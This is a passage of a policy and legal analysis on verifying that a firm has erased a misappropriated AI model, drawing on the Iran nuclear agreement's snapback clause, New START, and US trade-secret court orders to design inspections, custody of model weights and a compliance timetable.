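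The checklist did not require the IAEA to conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. The agreement delayed a later round of relief until there was a broader finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use or eight years had passed, whichever came first. A could divide relief in the same way, restoring some benefits when inspectors certify that the firm has erased the declared copies and the rest after the search for undeclared ones. A can't cite the Iran agreement as legal authority, because the Security Council said that the agreement set no precedent for other states.

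### The snapback clause and its use in 2025

The agreement also had a way to bring the sanctions back, known as snapback. A participating state that believed another was seriously failing to meet its commitments could first use a dispute procedure lasting up to 35 days, unless the participants extended it, and then notify the Security Council. The sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Russia or China could not use it to stop the sanctions from returning.

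The United States left the agreement in 2018. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) recounts that Iran complied at first and later resumed prohibited activities. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended inspections. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and six old resolutions came back into force on the night of 27 September, New York time.

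The snapback clause worked as its drafters intended, but it did not get the inspectors back in. Iran said it would suspend its 9 September agreement with the IAEA on renewed inspections. By November 2026 it had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and its highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Snapback is probably not the main reason, because the inspectors had lost access after the bombing, two months before the Europeans used the clause.

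Enforcement has also been weak. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries blocked an extension of the expert panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions. The panel's proposed members had never won approval.

Under the Iran agreement's snapback clause, one state's belief that another had failed to comply was enough to start the process. Iran objected that the Europeans had lost the right to use the clause and had skipped the dispute procedure, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The Europeans answered in the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) that they had started that procedure in January 2020. A and B could improve on the clause by requiring a finding by the inspectors rather than relying on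 A's own opinion. The tribunal could then give B 30 days to correct the failure, and if B did not, A could withdraw any benefits it had restored.

The resolution was also due to expire on 18 October 2025 whether or not Iran was complying, and only snapback could prevent that. The Europeans triggered it seven weeks before the deadline. B would have a similar incentive to stall until monitoring ended, so the monitoring period should pause whenever B refuses access.

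Russia maintains that the resolution expired on that date and that the Council has finished with the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Western governments treat the sanctions as still in force. A written closing decision, instead of an automatic expiry, would make it harder for A and B to end up in the same dispute.

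### Who judges compliance

The IAEA reports its findings but can't impose penalties, which are up to the Security Council and governments. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia instead used a joint commission that decided by consensus. A commission of that kind can't rule against a state that stays away. In January 2023, the US State Department reported that Russia had refused to reschedule inspections and had not met in the commission since October 2021 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

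The inspectors should therefore report facts, and the tribunal should decide whether those facts amount to compliance. An arbitral panel that dissolves after giving its award can't make that decision, so A and B would have to agree to keep the panel in place until the case closes.

Domestic courts have supervised this kind of order before. In *Epic Systems Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, a jury in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that Tata, an Indian technology company, had misappropriated trade secrets from Epic, which makes software for hospitals. In November 2016 the court barred Tata from using or keeping Epic's files anywhere in the world and appointed Samuel Rubin, of the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, to check that it complied.

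Rubin's appointment ran for two years, and the court could extend it. He could enter at any time, question any employee who might help, and examine Tata's servers, shared drives and logs to confirm that none of Epic's files remained. Tata had 60 court days to file a sworn report on its compliance. Epic paid Rubin, but the court could shift the cost to Tata if Tata broke the order. The order lasted four years, because the judge thought the information would have limited value by 2020.

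Tata objected that Rubin had been Epic's expert witness in the same case. The judge considered Rubin's existing knowledge of Tata's systems an advantage, and only barred him and his firm from working as Epic's experts in the case again. B would reasonably refuse an inspector with that history. In *TicketNetwork v. CEATS*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas instead appointed two neutral forensic examiners and ordered the accused company to pay for the investigation. A and B should follow the Texas approach. B should pay in advance into an account that the tribunal controls, so that it can't stop the work by withholding fees.

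The inspectors also need faster access than they had in Iran. A dispute over an undeclared site there could take 24 days: 14 for Iran and the IAEA to reach an arrangement, seven for a commission of the participants to advise, and three for Iran to act on the advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice, and a state can't refuse them. But someone can copy M-1 in 13 minutes, so B's police should seal a suspected site as soon as the inspectors name it.

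### Protecting the firm's lawful secrets

B has good reason to worry about what the inspectors will see, because they will be looking through the firm's lawful models, training data and customer files on behalf of a state whose companies compete with the firm. Chatham House says China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention for a similar reason.

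Under the Wisconsin order, Epic could send the monitor, Rubin, information in confidence, but without the court's permission he could reveal only the steps he had taken and any evidence of violations. A's developer should be able to send inspectors information in confidence, with the same limits on what they can reveal, and nobody who has recently worked for that developer should be an inspector.

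Software can limit what the inspectors see. They could bring a computer that reads each large file, compares it with a sample of M-1's weights and displays only "match", "no match" or "could not tell". The inspectors would have to connect the drives themselves, because the firm could otherwise feed the computer harmless files. They would open a file only if the computer displayed "match" or "could not tell". Afterwards the computer would stay in the building, and the firm could melt the computer's drives to protect its secrets, just as melting the firm's own drives protects M.

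### What the custodian should keep

After the firm has erased M-1, the inspectors still need something to compare suspicious files with. American courts have sometimes had the original equipment preserved. In *Vision Point of Sale, Inc. v. Haas* (2004), an Illinois court had the defendant buy new computers, let the plaintiff's expert check them for the plaintiff's data, and store the old ones for forensic examination. The defendant paid 75% of the examination costs and the plaintiff paid 25%.

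Someone could also steal the stored copy of M-1. If the chance of theft is 1% a year and the custodian keeps the file for almost three years, the total risk is nearly 3%, not much lower than the 4% chance in the earlier example that a hidden copy remains after two clean searches. The tribunal would also have trouble checking the custodian's precautions. Scher and Thiergart point out that it may be easy to verify that a data centre can prevent the theft of chips, but harder to verify the much higher security that weights need. An encrypted drive in a vault, with no network connection, is easier to check than a working data centre, but someone could still bribe the custodian's staff.

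| What the custodian keeps | What it can recognise | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of M-1 | Exact copies only | Nothing useful |
| Sample of 0.1% of the weights | Altered versions too, if the weights are in their original order | Nothing that runs |
| Difference between M-1 and M | Whatever a full copy can, once A's developer supplies M | Nothing that runs, unless the thief also has M |
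| Full copy | Exact copies and most altered versions | M-1 |

A hash is perfectly safe but can't be used to recognise an altered model. A sample of the weights is harder to defeat. For M-1, a 0.1% sample would be 500 million numbers, or 1 GB. After further fine-tuning, most of those numbers would still be close to their old values, while an unrelated model's would not. But the firm could rearrange the units within each layer without changing what the model does, and the sample would no longer match. Experts with the whole model could often work out the new order.

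The custodian can get nearly all the benefit of a full copy of M-1 without holding one, because M still exists. A's developer could bring M to a secure room, where experts would subtract its weights from M-1's and store only the difference. Whenever the tribunal needed M-1, they could rebuild it by adding M's weights back. A's developer would have to transport M each time, which carries its own risk. It must also never receive the difference file, since that would give it the firm's fine-tuning. Because M-1 might be dangerous, this seems better than storing a full copy.

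The same method would be a mistake for M-2, because the difference would be (L − M)/2, and anyone with L could use it to recover M. The custodian needs only M-2's hash and the merge settings, because experts can recreate M-2 from M and L. The experts should test this before the firm erases the original.

### When to close the case

Nobody can prove that no copy exists, so the tribunal needs another test of whether B has complied. A list of specific checks is fairer to B than a maximum probability of a hidden copy, such as 5%, because any estimate of that probability depends partly on A's initial suspicion, which B can't change. With a list, B also knows what it has to do, and A can't keep asking for more searches. The estimated probabilities are still useful earlier, when the tribunal decides how many searches to put on the list.

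The IAEA's board ended its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work on this basis in December 2015, noting that Iran had carried out all the activities in an agreed plan for clarifying that work (IAEA, 2016). For international limits on AI more generally, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it still unclear which conditions should decide when to relax them.

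The tribunal should close the case when B has completed every stage, the inspectors have explained every missing copy and lead, and the monitoring period has ended. Two years of monitoring, as in the *Epic* case, seems reasonable for a commercial breach, because lawful models will probably have overtaken M-1 by then. If M-1 can find flaws in power station software, monitoring should last until the operators have fixed those flaws. The monitor would make unannounced visits, test the firm's public services and check what its chips are running. The last check will be the least reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is much easier to detect the creation of a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

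The closing decision should list the checks and record that they revealed no further copy, not that no copy exists. A could reopen the case with evidence of a particular copy, but not on general suspicion.

### The timetable for M-1, M-2 and M-3

Suppose B agrees on 1 March 2027 to carry out the judgment, and both states accept the tribunal's timetable, including the search, as part of what B must do. A is still withholding $30 million of computing time a year. A will restore half when B has paid compensation and the inspectors have certified the erasure, and the other half when the inspectors finish the search. It should withhold nothing during the monitoring period, because by then B will have done nearly everything it owes.

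| Stage and deadline | M-1 | M-2 | M-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, 1 March 2027 | Seal every known copy | Seal every known copy | Take down the firm's download page and publish a notice |
| Inventory, 31 March; checked by 30 April | All copies, checkpoints and related files | The same, plus the merge settings | M's stored answers, and every model trained on them |
| Custody, 14 May | Difference from M, a sample and a hash | Hash and merge settings | Encrypted copy of M's answers |
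| Erasure, 30 June | All listed files | All listed files | M's answers, but not M-3 |
| Search, 31 December 2027 | Full search | Full search | No search for public copies; small-model experiments to measure M's contribution |
| Monitoring, to 31 December 2029 | Visits and tests | Visits and tests | Check the training text of the firm's next model |
| Closing, 31 January 2030 | Destroy the custodian's files | Destroy the custodian's files | Destroy the custodian's copy of the answers |

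Anyone can download M-3, but a custodian still needs to keep M's answers so that the inspectors can check that the firm has left them out of its next training set. Hashes alone would miss any answers that the firm had reworded.

Suppose the firm files its inventory on time, but on 30 April three of M-1's checkpoints are still unaccounted for. On 3 May the firm explains that two of them never existed because the system crashed while saving them, which matches the storage records. The third went to an outside backup company. B refuses to let the inspectors into that company's building, saying the building holds other customers' data.

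On 12 May the tribunal rules that B has missed the inventory stage. The later stages are on hold, and the tribunal will presume that the checkpoint still exists until B shows otherwise. A has not yet restored any benefits that it could withdraw, so it keeps withholding the full $30 million a year. B gives in on 21 May. The inspectors find the checkpoint on a backup drive, seal it and finish checking the inventory on 11 June, six weeks late.

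Every later deadline moves by six weeks, so the erasure is now due on 11 August and the search on 11 February 2028. B's universities get each half of their computing time back six weeks later than planned, which costs them about $1.7 million per half, or $3.5 million in all.

The delay also gave someone more than two weeks to copy the checkpoint. If A now thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden copy, two clean searches would still leave a 14% chance. A third clean search, equally good and independent of the others, would lower it to about 6%. The tribunal should add this third search to the list and start it with the backup company's staff and records.
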